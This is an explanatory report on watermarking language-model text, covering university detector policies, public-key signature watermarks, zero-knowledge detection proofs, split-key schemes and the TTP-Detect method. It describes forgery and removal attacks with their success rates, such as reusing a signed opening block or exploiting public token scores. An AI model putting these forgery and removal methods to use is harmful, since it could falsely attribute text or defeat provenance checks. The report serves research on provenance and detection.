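Universities have more experience with AI detectors, and several limit their use as evidence. The University of Glasgow tells staff that misconduct investigations should never rely on detection software. Lakehead University's 2025–26 guidance, *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations*, strongly advises against using a detector's result as the only evidence. Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* warns that false positives and false negatives affect how much weight a report can carry.

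The reasons behind these policies apply only partly to watermarks. A watermark's false positive rate does not depend on the writer's first language, but a student who used Claude to correct their English could still be correctly flagged for something the course allowed. Glasgow also forbids staff from uploading student work to external systems, because this may breach data protection rules. That would rule out sending essays to a provider's detector, however accurate it is.

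Mondaq's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* reports that on January 28, 2026, a New York court refused to dismiss a student's lawsuit against Adelphi University over an accusation of AI use. The court held that Adelphi's finding of plagiarism was without merit because the university had not considered the student's evidence. The guide cites *Yang v. Neprash* as a counterexample. The Adelphi ruling was about fair procedure, so a more accurate detector would not have fixed the problem.

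One university made the same objection when a student accused it of using AI. Library Learning Space describes the case, which was summarised by the OIA, the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales. An MBA student complained that a detection tool had found AI-generated text in the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied using AI and replied that such tools "did not provide conclusive and reliable results".

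People who expect to face such questions can keep evidence. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* advises organisations to decide which uses of AI need a record of who wrote and edited the text. A student could keep the essay's version history and the prompts as a similar record, and an examiner could ask the student to explain the argument in person. Bassett, in *Does ‘AI‑watermarking’ mean the party is over for cheating students?*, would rather educators redesign assessments to demonstrate learning than police the use of AI.

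## Public-key watermarks and zero-knowledge proofs of detection

A student accused based on a watermark cannot repeat the test, because the key needed to run it could also let them forge the watermark. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, give two reasons for not leaving the test to the provider. Someone who wants to know whether a model wrote a summary of their medical record may not want to show the summary to the provider. A provider accused in court of generating a harmful text should not decide whether the text carries its watermark.

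Cryptographers have proposed two remedies. The first replaces the shared key with a pair of keys, so that anyone can test a text but only the provider can watermark one. The second leaves the key with the provider, which must prove that it ran the test correctly.

### Public detection and public verifiability

The first remedy builds on digital signatures. A signer generates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. The signature is a string of a few hundred bits or more. Nobody without the secret key should be able to produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. The check fails if even one character of the message changes.

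Public detection means anyone can run the watermark test. Public verifiability also requires that running the test does not help anyone forge the watermark. A provider that published its Gumbel-max key would achieve only public detection. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues point out that attackers could use the key to flood the detector with human writing that carries the watermark. The provider could then no longer use the watermark to rebut a false accusation.

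One intermediate design trains two neural networks, one to embed the watermark and one to detect it, and publishes only the detector. *PVMark* objects that an attacker could use the detector to reconstruct the secret embedding network.

Papers use these terms differently. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues call their scheme "publicly detectable", although they also prove a form of unforgeability. *PVMark* uses "public verifiability" to describe a secret detector whose operator proves that the detector ran correctly.

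### A signature hidden in the words

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues first released their scheme in 2023. With its most compact blocks, it works like this:

1. The model writes an opening block of 16 characters as usual.
2. The provider hashes this block and signs the hash, which gives a signature of 328 bits.
3. An error-correcting code lengthens the signature to 360 bits, so that a verifier can still recover it if two bits are wrong.
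4. The provider combines these bits with a second hash of the opening block, which makes them look random.
5. The model writes another 16 characters and redraws them until a one-bit hash of this block and the blocks since the opening matches the first bit, much as in the earlier scheme for chosen verifiers.
6. The provider repeats this for each remaining bit.

A verifier recomputes the hashes, recovers the signature and checks it against the opening block with the public key. This takes about 0.01 seconds if the verifier knows where the signature starts. Otherwise, the verifier tries every possible starting point. The blocks consist of characters rather than tokens because copied text may split into different tokens.

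Unmarked text has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so a university could test millions of essays without the false positives that make a statistical detector's results hard to interpret.

In predictable text, the model may write the same characters on every attempt, and their hash may not match the required value. After a set number of attempts, the provider accepts the closest block and relies on the error-correcting code to correct the mismatch. The code can correct only two such errors, so at a third difficult block the sampler has to keep redrawing until it finds a match. In tests, allowing two errors removed most of the very long delays.

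One signature took up about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and about 2,000 tokens with blocks of 32 characters. The researchers stopped the model from ending its answer before the signature was complete, which would be impractical for a chatbot that often gives short answers. The 600-word threat from the earlier example would be too short to carry a signature.

A provider can shorten the marked text by putting more bits in each block, but the model then needs more attempts to generate each matching block. With one bit per block, it writes about twice as many characters as it keeps. Two bits per block need four attempts each but half as many blocks, so the total work stays the same. Eight bits need 256 attempts per block and 16 times the total work. A block of 16 characters also rarely has that many plausible wordings.

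The minimum length also depends on how predictable the text is. In the earlier example, half the tokens were forced and half had probability 0.5, so there was an average of half a bit of choice per token. A distortion-free scheme would need at least about 656 such tokens to carry 328 bits.

To check quality, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo score 250 continuations from each version of the scheme and from unmarked generation. Average scores were between 27 and 40 out of 100, with no clear difference between marked and unmarked text. The researchers also prove that nobody can efficiently distinguish the two without the public key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues object that this is an odd guarantee for a public-key scheme, because everyone has the public key and can use it to find the mark.

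*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) shows how to extend the scheme to carry a message or identify a user while keeping detection public. Anyone could then read the identifier in any marked text, so a provider would have to consider its users' privacy before embedding account numbers.

### What the signature covers

The proof of unforgeability relies on the fact that any text that passes the test contains an opening block with a valid signature. If the provider never marked a text containing that block, the forger must have broken the signature scheme, which cryptographers consider infeasible.

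With these settings, the proof requires a forgery to match only 16 characters of genuine marked text, although Fairoze, Garg and colleagues write that it must contain "an overwhelming portion" of such text. The signature covers only the opening block, and the rest of the text carries the signature's bits.

Suppose a genuine answer begins with "The company said", which is 16 characters. A forger can read the 360 bits from that answer, keep the opening and have any model write a different statement, redrawing each block until it gives the right bit. This takes no more work than the provider's own watermarking. The researchers describe a similar attack and make it harder by including earlier blocks in each hash, so a forger cannot replace blocks independently. But a forger who writes the new text from start to finish can still match each bit in turn.

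The researchers say they can adapt the scheme to require a longer overlap. If the provider signed the first 1,000 tokens, for example, a forger would have to keep all of them. The signature would still not cover the text that carries it.

The mark is also fragile. If someone changes a character in the opening block, the signature no longer matches. If someone replaces a word halfway through with another of the same length, the hashes of about 180 later blocks change and about 90 of them give the wrong bit, but the code can correct only two errors. Adding or deleting a letter also shifts all the later block boundaries. A single edit of any of these kinds would barely weaken a Gumbel-max mark.

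A longer text can contain several signatures, and one intact signature is enough for detection. An unedited stretch must be about 2,000 tokens long, twice the length of a single signature, to guarantee that it contains an intact one. The researchers acknowledge that the mark is easy to remove deliberately.

### The conflict between tolerating edits and preventing forgery

Suppose a watermarked letter states that a tenant paid the rent, and someone inserts "never" before "paid". A detector that tolerates small edits should still find the watermark in the altered letter, so it cannot also reject all text the provider did not write.

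*Two Halves Make a Whole* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a publicly detectable watermark with a yes-or-no answer cannot both tolerate edits and resist falsification if both requirements are defined by the number of edits. Secret-key watermarks face the same dilemma, since they usually tolerate small edits and therefore small falsifications.

Fan, Tang and colleagues propose embedding two public marks, one that survives edits and one that does not. If a verifier finds only the first, someone has probably edited the text after it was marked. Milis and colleagues describe a 2026 scheme by Feng and colleagues that also combines a robust signal with a fragile one, but it is not designed for public detection.

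A provider can also sign the meaning of the content instead of its exact form. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) studies this for images. The provider signs an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image and that should barely change when someone compresses or resizes the image. An ordinary image watermark carries the embedding and the signature. The verifier extracts both, checks the signature and compares the signed embedding with a new one computed from the image.

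This scheme is provably robust and unforgeable if its components are secure. In particular, attackers must not be able to find a different picture with a similar embedding. But a public detector includes the neural network, so attackers can calculate which small changes to the pixels will produce the embedding they want.

The researchers tested this on SSCD, a network designed to recognise copied images. It originally scored 0.986 at telling altered copies from unrelated pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, its score fell to 0.057, so it nearly always rated unrelated pictures as more similar than real copies. The attack took somewhat longer to defeat better networks, but it defeated every one the researchers tested.

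A similar scheme for text would need an embedding that changes when someone inserts "never" into a sentence but not when someone rephrases it. The watermark would also have to carry much more data than text can hold. The image watermark the researchers considered holds at most about 200 bits, while the shortest signature they list at the standard security level has 384 bits. They suggest storing the signature and embedding in a database and hiding only a reference to them in the image.

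### DHMark

DHMark, the registry scheme Fu and colleagues published in August 2026, likewise keeps the signature outside the content. The text carries only evidence for the 32-bit number of a signed record, and the verifier doesn't need to recover that number exactly.

The provider turns the 32 bits into 96 check bits, each of which shows whether the sum of three of the original bits is odd or even. While the model writes, every candidate token counts as a vote of 0 or 1 on one check bit. The sampler chooses among the candidates whose votes match their check bits. If none match, it draws a token as usual, which happened for about 27% of tokens.

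The verifier takes the majority vote on each check bit and counts how many of the resulting bits match each signed record. An edit corrupts only a few votes, because a token's vote depends only on that token, the four tokens before it and a public context. This context includes the prompt, the model and the sampling settings. Someone who finds an anonymous text may not know these, and so may be unable to test it.

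The main tests used texts of 2,000 tokens. With 500 tokens, the detector accepted every unedited text, but only 80% of texts after the researchers randomly deleted a tenth of the tokens. Longer numbers also made the mark less robust. With 128-bit numbers in 2,000 tokens, the detector accepted 60% of texts after the researchers replaced a tenth of the tokens. A full signature would be even longer, which supports the decision to keep it in the registry.

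The reported false positive results are not good evidence of a low false positive rate, because the test described in the paper cannot explain them. Unmarked text should agree with about half of any record's check bits by chance, as Fu and colleagues note. About half of ordinary texts should therefore pass as watermarked at their default threshold of 50% agreement, and nearly all should pass at the 30% threshold they also tried. Yet the detector rejected all 30 ordinary texts at both thresholds.

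A threshold of 70% would make more sense. An unmarked text with 85 usable check bits would then match a given record about once in 9,000 tries. At this threshold, the detector accepted 94% of marked texts, averaged across unedited and edited versions. A verifier who searched a large registry would need an even stricter threshold.

DHMark is also not yet publicly verifiable. In the intended design, the provider uses a secret number to calculate each token's vote, and the verifier can check a proposed vote with a public key. But each token has only 192 possible votes, because it votes 0 or 1 on one of 96 check bits. Anyone with the public key can therefore find the real vote by trying them all, and then forge marks for existing records. The signatures only stop a forger from adding new records. The prototype uses a placeholder for the public check, and Fu and colleagues say that stronger protection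 would need more cryptography.

### Proving that a private detector ran correctly

*PVMark* leaves the key and the detector with the provider and adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

The provider first publishes a hash of its secret key, called a commitment. The hash does not reveal the key, but it prevents the provider from switching to another key later. In a dispute, the provider runs the detector and proves a statement such as "I know the key behind this commitment, and with it 100 of these 200 tokens are green."

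The text, the green count and the detector's settings are public, while the key and which tokens are green stay secret. If a quarter of all tokens are green by chance, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 100 is more than eight standard deviations above that, so the verifier can conclude that the text matches the key. A low count would support the provider's claim that the text is not marked.

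To build the proof, the provider translates the detector into equations. For each token, the equations show that the provider hashed the key with the surrounding tokens, compared the result with a fixed limit and counted the token if it was green. The method also works for SynthID-Text and for a watermark that carries 24 bits, so a provider could prove that it decoded an identifier correctly.

The provider has to design its watermark for these proofs from the start. Ordinary green-list code shuffles the whole vocabulary, and SynthID-Text uses a random number generator that would take many equations to express in a proof. *PVMark* replaces both with hash functions made mostly of additions and multiplications, so its detector would not work on text marked with the original functions.

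Proving each token separately would be slow, so the fastest version processes tokens in batches and folds the batches into a single proof. On a server, setting up and creating the proof took about 16 seconds for a green-list watermark and 32 seconds for SynthID-Text, which uses 30 values per token. Checking a proof took at most two seconds. These times are acceptable for a court case but too long for screening every post on a social network.

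The public count could also help an attacker. Someone who gets proofs for two texts that differ in one word can compare the counts and learn which word fits the watermark better. The provider would therefore have to limit requests for proofs.

*PVMark* also does nothing for the patient who wants to keep a medical summary private, because the text is part of the public statement. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, solve this by hiding the text from the provider. The method uses a type of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but working out which power someone used is infeasible:

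1. The auditor converts a token and its context into a number, raises it to a random power and sends the result to the provider.
2. The provider raises this to its own secret power and proves that it used the one behind its public key.
3. The auditor reverses the random power. The remaining number determines whether the token is green.

The auditor can send all the tokens together and then count the green ones. The provider learns how many tokens it processed but not what they were. It can refuse to answer, but the auditor would notice a false answer. The auditor can later show the text and the record of the exchange to a court, which can check the result without the provider.

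VOW detected 99.4% of watermarked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones. But an auditor who learns which tokens are green can use them to forge a watermarked text. Luan, Zhang and colleagues did this, and all three green-list detectors they tried identified the forgeries as watermarked. A positive result is therefore convincing only if whoever produced the text did not use the detector's output to write it.

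### Edited text and service audits

Courts and universities usually examine texts that someone may have edited, but a service audit can use unedited text. Suppose an honest company pays a reseller for answers from an expensive model, keeps them exactly as they arrived, and suspects that some came from a cheaper model. Luan, Zhang and colleagues call this substitution model downgrading.

| | Dispute over a found text | Service audit |
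|---|---|---|
| Person checking | Often a stranger to the exchange | The customer who received the answer |
| Edits | Likely | None |
| Prompt | Usually missing | Known |
| Possible cheat | The writer, an editor or a forger | The reseller or the provider |
| Missing mark | Weak evidence | Strong evidence, if every answer should carry one |

In a dispute, a signature that breaks when one word changes is of little use, because a guilty person can change a word. Statistical watermarks work better here, including designs that publish part of the key so that anyone can run the test. In a service audit, the customer has no reason to alter the answer, so a missing or broken signature points to the reseller. Because signatures almost never produce false positives, the customer also doesn't have to argue about thresholds.

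The scheme by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues would still be a poor choice against a dishonest reseller. The reseller could buy one genuine answer, reuse its first 16 characters and have the cheap model write the rest to match the signature. The customer might notice that many answers start with the same text, but would have to look for this.

Sending a signature alongside the answer is simpler than hiding one in its words. The model's developer would sign the model's name, the time, the prompt and every character of the answer. An ECDSA signature, a common type, takes up 64 bytes, works for answers of any length and doesn't require the model to resample any text. The signature would be lost if someone copied and pasted the answer, but an auditing customer can save it when it arrives. Hiding the signature in the words makes sense only if the software between the developer and the customer passes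 on nothing but the text.

Neither kind of signature is enough for a customer who suspects the developer, because the developer holds the secret key and could sign a cheap model's answer in the expensive model's name. The signature would show that the developer vouched for the answer, but not which model wrote it. It could still help in a lawsuit if other evidence of the substitution emerged.

### Who owns the key and how good the detector is

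A public key is only a number, so anyone can generate a key pair, publish the public key under a well-known provider's name and produce text that passes the test. Passing the test shows that the text matches the key, but the verifier still needs a reliable way to link the key to an organisation.

A proof that a detector ran correctly does not show that the detector is good. A provider could commit to a detector that flags half of all human essays and still produce a valid proof for every mistake. Luan, Zhang and colleagues therefore require the provider to sign and publish the full specification before using the watermark, including the tokeniser, the threshold and a rule that repeated phrases count only once. Outsiders can then see how the detector works and object to a bad rule.

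The provider must also commit to its key before the text is written. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could search for a key under which a human-written text appears watermarked, commit to that key, and give a valid proof. If the detector has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, trying a few thousand keys on the text will probably produce a match.

Even with an early commitment, someone has to measure how often the detector is wrong. With a public-key watermark, a university could do this itself by testing essays written before language models existed, but with *PVMark* it would have to ask the provider to run and prove every test. At 16 seconds per test, 100,000 essays would take one server about 18 days.

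## Publishing half the key, and testing without any key

The protocol by Luan and colleagues still needs the provider's cooperation, and one edit can break a public-key signature. Two statistical methods from 2026 are meant to let outsiders test for a watermark even in edited text. Milis and colleagues split a watermark between two keys and publish one of them. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* presents *TTP-Detect*, which uses no key and compares a suspect text with samples of the provider's marked and unmarked output.

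### How much a public detector helps an attacker

Providers restrict their detectors because attackers could use the results to remove or forge a watermark. Anthropic, for example, offers its detector to eligible organisations in a private preview. But people can already remove most watermarks by paraphrasing, so Milis and colleagues asked how much a public detector would add to the risk. They write that researchers had assumed the danger without measuring it.

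Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, answered 1,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with human answers. The attackers tried to remove the mark from the model's marked answers, which averaged 360 tokens. They also tried to forge the mark by making 1,000 human answers, averaging 220 tokens, test as marked. The detector's false positive rate was 1 in 1,000.

The table shows how often the attackers succeeded with no detector, with a detector that gave only a yes-or-no answer, and with one that gave the score of every token. The removal figures are for paraphrasing, and the forgery figures are for whichever of two methods worked better.

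| Watermark and goal | No detector | Yes or no | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, removal | 70% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Green list, removal | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gumbel-max, forgery | 0.2% | 0.6% | 56% |
| Green list, forgery | 0.4% | 1.1% | 79% |

A yes-or-no detector adds little to the risk of watermark removal or forgery. In these tests, it raised the removal rate by 6 to 11 percentage points, and attackers changed the text slightly less. The forgery rate stayed at about 1% or below. Token scores are far more dangerous, mainly because they make forgery practical. A detector that returns a p-value reveals nearly as much as one that returns token scores, but the attacker needs at least twice as many queries, which a provider can limit.

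### Splitting the watermark between two keys

Milis and colleagues' defense builds on *TextSeal*, a Meta watermark that uses two keys so that the same prompt can produce different answers. Before each token, the sampler picks one of the keys at random and uses it to choose the token by the Gumbel-max rule. The provider publishes one key, or a detector that uses it, and keeps the other private. Engineers proposed the same idea for video in 1997.

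The public detector computes the usual Gumbel-max score under the public key. About half of the tokens were chosen under the private key, so their public scores look like those of unmarked text. The provider's full detector adds the scores under both keys.

The split makes the public test much weaker. Suppose a marked text has 200 tokens, each chosen at probability 0.5. Under the public key, half of the tokens score 1.5 on average and the other half score 1, so the sum averages 250. The threshold is still about 247, so the public detector finds just under 60% of such texts, while the full detector finds about 95%. If the provider had used a single key for every token, its detector would have found more than 99.9%.

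Milis and colleagues measured a similar gap. In the first 100 tokens of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the public key alone detected 25% of the watermarks, and both keys together detected 58%. On complete answers, the rates were 91% and 98.3%. An outsider with only the public key can therefore test a long answer fairly well, but will fail to detect the watermark in most short emails.

The coin flip also weakens the provider's detection somewhat. The full detector has no record of which key chose each token, so it counts both scores, one of which is always noise. *TextSeal2*, the successor by Sander and colleagues, avoids this by merging the keys. It converts each key's r for a token into a value on the normal bell curve, adds the two values and divides by √2. The result behaves like the output of a single key, and every token carries part of the signal from both.

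TextSeal2's public key alone detected 27% of watermarked answers from Qwen3.5-9B at 100 tokens and 67% at 200. Both keys together detected 63% and 91%. A provider could merge more keys and give each verifier a different one. The full detector worked as well with four keys as with two, but each key alone becomes weaker as more are added. Sander and colleagues did not analyse how attackers might exploit the public key.

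### Checking whether the two halves agree

The private key lets the provider look for tampering. An attacker who uses the public detector can deliberately raise or lower the public score, but not the private one. In a genuine text the two scores should be about equal, because the coin is fair. A public score far above the private one suggests forgery, and one far below it suggests removal.

To decide how large a gap is suspicious, the provider subtracts each token's private score from its public score and adds up the differences. In a genuine text, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The provider can therefore repeatedly flip the signs at random and count how often the new total is at least as high as the original.

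For example, suppose a text has only four tokens, with differences of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.3. The total is 3.7. There are 16 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these numbers, and two give a total of 3.7 or more: the real one and the one with four plus signs. The p-value is 2 in 16, or 12.5%, which is no evidence of forgery. If a text had ten tokens, all with positive differences, only one of 1,024 sign patterns would give a total that high, and the p-value would be just under 1 in 1,000. For real texts, Milis and colleagues use 50,000 random sign patterns, which takes about a quarter of a second.

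The provider first runs the full detector. If the detector finds a mark, the provider tests for forgery. Otherwise, the provider tests for removal. The table shows the results for three human-written answers of about 200 words each, which the researchers altered to pass the public detector. It gives p-values as odds, and the threshold for each test is 1 in 1,000.

| Topic of the answer | Public key | Both keys | Forgery test | Provider's verdict |
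|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing a ring | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 600 | Not run | Unmarked |
| Flat taxes | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 4,200 | Forged |
| A video game | 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 130 | Marked |

The provider judges the first two correctly. The third forgery succeeds because its public score is high enough for it to pass the combined test, but not far enough above the private score to look suspicious.

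The forgery test rarely flags genuine text. At a nominal error rate of 1 in 1,000, it wrongly flagged about 10 of 5,992 untouched marked answers (0.17%). About 6 would be expected, and the difference could easily be chance. Either the watermark test or the removal test can flag unmarked text, so about 2 in 1,000 unmarked texts are flagged.

### What gets past both tests

The next table shows results for attackers who had the public key's token scores and ignored the imbalance test. For removal, it also shows results for attackers with no detector.

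| Attack | Fooled the public detector | Also fooled the full detector | Also escaped the imbalance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery, 10% of words changed | 56% | 23% | 18% |
| Forgery, 20% of words changed | 99% | 85% | 19% |
| Forgery, 40% of words changed | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Removal, 10% of words changed, no detector | 32% | 7% | 7% |
| Removal, 10% of words changed, token scores | 99.8% | 79% | 32% |
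| Removal, 20% of words changed, no detector | 63% | 27% | 27% |
| Removal, 20% of words changed, token scores | 99.9% | 99% | 3% |
| Removal by paraphrase, no detector | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Removal by paraphrase, token scores | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The public scores help an attacker remove the watermark only if the attacker wants to change very few words. An attacker who changes more leaves an obvious imbalance and would do better to paraphrase the text without using the detector. Forgery, however, almost never works without a detector, so the 18% or 19% of forgeries that survive are a new risk.

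Milis and colleagues got similar results when they split a green-list watermark and SynthID-Text in the same way. In a test with 17 languages, an average of 18% of Gumbel-max forgeries survived, ranging from 4% in Hindi to 36% in Pashto. The differences between languages are uncertain because each language had fewer than 100 texts.

Attackers who know about the imbalance test do better by keeping the gap small. Up to 45% of their forgeries passed both of the provider's tests, so the provider would wrongly attribute them to its model. At that 45% rate, the full detector rejected about 30% of the forgeries and the imbalance test flagged about another 25%. These attackers also removed the watermark from up to 99% of texts, but heavier paraphrasing without any detector removed it from 98%.

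The 45% figure applies to attackers who can see at least the public p-value. Milis and colleagues expect a real public detector to return only yes or no, which would keep forgery near 1%. But a provider can restrict the output this way only by running the detector itself. If it publishes half the key, anyone can compute every token's score with no query limit, so the risk of forgery is higher. An online yes-or-no service lowers that risk, but outsiders must again send in their texts and trust the answers.

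Ordinary paraphrasing weakens both halves equally, so the imbalance test almost never flags it. Milis and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the public key a longer window of preceding tokens, so that edits would damage the public signal faster. But the share of paraphrased 300-token answers that escaped both tests rose from 75% to 90%, because the full detector lost more detections than the imbalance test gained. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, also give their two keys different windows, and their detector classifies a text as intact, tampered with or unmarked.

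The imbalance test also misses forgers who learn the watermark from a collection of marked texts, because their forgeries affect both halves of the key equally. These forgeries mostly succeeded when the watermark used a two-token window, but at most 3% succeeded with the three-token window used in the main experiments. A provider faces this risk whether or not it publishes a key.

### TTP-Detect

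TTP stands for "trusted third party", which could be an accredited forensic laboratory. The laboratory needs an interface to the provider's model with a switch that turns the watermark on or off. It doesn't need the key or the provider's detector, or to know which watermarking method the provider uses.

The laboratory first prepares a proxy, a small open model that learns to tell marked output from unmarked:

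1. It sends the provider the openings of 6,000 web texts and gets a marked and an unmarked continuation of each.
2. It trains the proxy, Qwen2.5-3B in the main experiments, to label these continuations correctly.

For each suspect text, the laboratory then makes a comparison:

1. It sends the first 50 tokens of the text to the provider and requests 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations.
2. The proxy turns the suspect text and the 32 samples into lists of numbers. The laboratory measures whether the suspect text lies closer to the marked samples or the unmarked ones.
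3. Another small model measures how predictable each text is, and the laboratory checks which group the suspect text resembles in this respect.
4. The laboratory combines the measurements into one score and compares it with a threshold set on texts known to be unmarked.

The provider takes about six seconds to generate the samples, and the laboratory's own calculations take less than two.

This can work even on distortion-free watermarks, because they preserve the model's probabilities only on average over all keys. If a provider keeps using one key, the watermark favours the same next word whenever the same few words come before it, and a proxy can probably detect traces of this pattern. The traces are faint because any particular run of four or five words seldom recurs.

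The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The proxy was trained on news-like web text, the same kind as in the first test set, but not on the long-form texts.

| Watermark | News-like: marked texts found | News-like: unmarked texts flagged | Long-form: marked texts found | Long-form: unmarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 98% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| Green list that never changes | 100% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
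| SynthID-Text | 86.5% | 7% | 87.5% | 21.5% |
| Hu and colleagues' unbiased watermark | 87% | 15.5% | 79.5% | 22.5% |

TTP-Detect works well on watermarks that visibly change the model's word choices and poorly on those that do not. This is a serious limitation because the watermarks now in production, including SynthID-Text, are distortion-free. The researchers did not test Gumbel-max by itself.

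Suppose a laboratory tested 10,000 texts, 500 of them marked, with the long-form error rates for SynthID-Text. It would flag about 438 marked texts and 2,043 unmarked ones, so only about 18% of the flagged texts would be marked. The test sets contained about 1,000 unmarked texts in all, too few to show whether the method could work with a threshold strict enough to flag only 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts.

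Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. The fixed green list was almost perfectly detectable at 100 tokens, while detection of the distortion-free watermarks was still improving at 300. Better samples may also help. When another model guessed the missing prompt behind each text, the chance that a marked text scored higher than an unmarked one rose by 7.7 percentage points, to 97.5%. But this pilot used only 50 pairs of texts and an ordinary green-list watermark.

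### What TTP-Detect cannot show about origin

TTP-Detect compares a text with marked and unmarked output from the provider's model and scores which it more closely resembles. An essay written by a student belongs to neither group but still gets a score. The unmarked texts in the experiments were all machine-written, so the false positive rates in the table do not apply to human writing. A university would have to measure that rate on essays by its own students.

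A match doesn't prove that the provider's model wrote the text, since a forger or a model trained on marked output might reproduce the same patterns. Unlike a test with the key, TTP-Detect shows only a resemblance, which is more convincing when the samples closely match the suspect text in subject and style.

The laboratory also needs the right model and key to be in service when it runs the test. If the provider has since retired the model or changed the key, new samples would not show the patterns the laboratory is looking for. To allow for this, it would have to keep a trained proxy and a stock of old samples for every version, and repeat the procedure for each provider that might be the source.

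### Trust and risk under the two methods

Neither method frees the verifier from the provider, but they depend on it for different things.

| | Published half of the key | Online yes-or-no detector | TTP-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | How well the text fits the public key | Whether the text passes the public test | Which of the provider's outputs the text resembles more |
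| Who sees the text | Only the verifier | The provider | The laboratory, and the provider sees the first 50 tokens |
| Whom the verifier must trust | The provider, to say whether a mark is forged | The provider, for every answer | The laboratory, and the provider to operate the switch honestly |
| Main risk to the provider | Up to 45% of careful forgeries pass all its tests | Slightly easier removal | Misuse of the switch, and frequent false matches |

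In Fu and colleagues' terms, publishing half the key gives public detection but not public verifiability. Nearly all of the careful forgeries made by editing words passed the public test, and someone with only the public key cannot tell them from genuine text. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full test to social media platforms, regulators, investigators and plagiarism services, which would let more people spot forgeries. But any licensee with both keys could also forge a mark that passes every test.

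With TTP-Detect's switch, a dishonest provider could return unmarked text in both positions, leaving the laboratory with nothing to detect. An honest provider would give anyone with access to the switch a way to get unmarked text from its model, along with thousands of labelled examples from which they could learn the watermark. The provider would therefore probably offer the switch only to laboratories under contract, and the public would have to rely on those laboratories.

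TTP-Detect comes from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and China's national computer emergency response centre, who want independent regulators to handle verification. Three of the five researchers behind the split key work at Meta, itself a provider, and Milis did the work during an internship there. Their design builds on Meta's watermark and leaves the final verdict to the provider. They disclose the 45% figure, but they ran the attacks only against their own implementations, so tests by outsiders would strengthen the case for publishing half the key.

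Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, also describes a watermark with several keys, but all of them are secret.

A provider that publishes half its key could also disown harmful text that its model wrote by claiming that the private half shows a forgery, and nobody without the private half could check. The provider could make such claims checkable by committing to the private key in advance and attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each forgery verdict, though Milis and colleagues do not propose this.

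## The root of trust: who vouches for the key and the detector

When a provider uses the private half of its key to declare a text forged, outsiders normally have to take its word. All the methods described so far depend on a party or component that people must trust because nothing further checks it. Security engineers call this the root of trust. A better method can move the root of trust to someone with less reason to lie, or make a lie easier to expose, but it can't remove the need for trust.

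### What a verifier takes on trust

Suppose a newspaper editor submits an anonymous article to a provider's detector and gets the result "watermark found". The table lists what the editor may have to believe before relying on it.

| Belief | How it could be false | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| The key belongs to the named provider | An impostor made the key, or someone stole it | A signed public record of the key |
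| The detector and threshold are the stated ones | The provider loosened the threshold or changed how it counts repeated phrases | A published specification, and a rerun by someone else with the key |
| The watermark was switched on | The model or product in question writes unmarked text | Dated samples of text from that product |
| The account table is true | Someone entered the wrong account or changed the entry | Request logs and payment records |
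| The provider answered honestly about this text | Staff changed the result | A second detector with the same key |

The account table matters only if the watermark carries an identifier. Whether the watermark was switched on matters mainly when the detector finds no watermark.

Outsiders can check very little of this for the watermarks now in use. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) sorts the public claims about text watermarks by whether settling them requires only public tools, the provider's cooperation, or auditing bodies that do not exist yet. The only claim outsiders could test on Claude itself was that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. People who inspected Claude's text found nothing to contradict it.

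Anthropic's claim that the watermark identifies no user is among the claims that need an auditing body. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no external test can tell whether a provider uses a single key or gives each customer a separate one, which would make texts traceable to customers. An auditor with the key could learn more by buying text through several unrelated accounts and testing all of it with that key. If the texts passed at the expected rate, the provider would not be using separate keys in place of a common one, but it could still be combining a common key with a second key for each customer.

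*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) calls this reliance on the provider a "trust bottleneck". Policymakers often overlook it. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) finds that many governance proposals assume regulators, researchers and platforms will be able to detect watermarks independently, which most current systems do not allow.

### Certificates and the C2PA trust list

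For images and other files, the industry has a more developed way to show whose key is whose. When a provider's software attaches a signed note to an image, the reader's software checks it in three steps:

1. It uses the public key that comes with the note to check that nobody has changed the signed content.
2. It reads the certificate, a statement signed by a certification authority that this public key belongs to the named company.
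3. It checks the authority's own certificate in the same way, and continues up the chain until it reaches a certificate on a list of trusted authorities.

The software accepts a certificate because it is on the list, and no higher authority vouches for it, so whoever maintains the list is the root of trust. C2PA (2025), the industry coalition behind the standard, compares the list to those that support secure websites and the European Union's electronic signatures.

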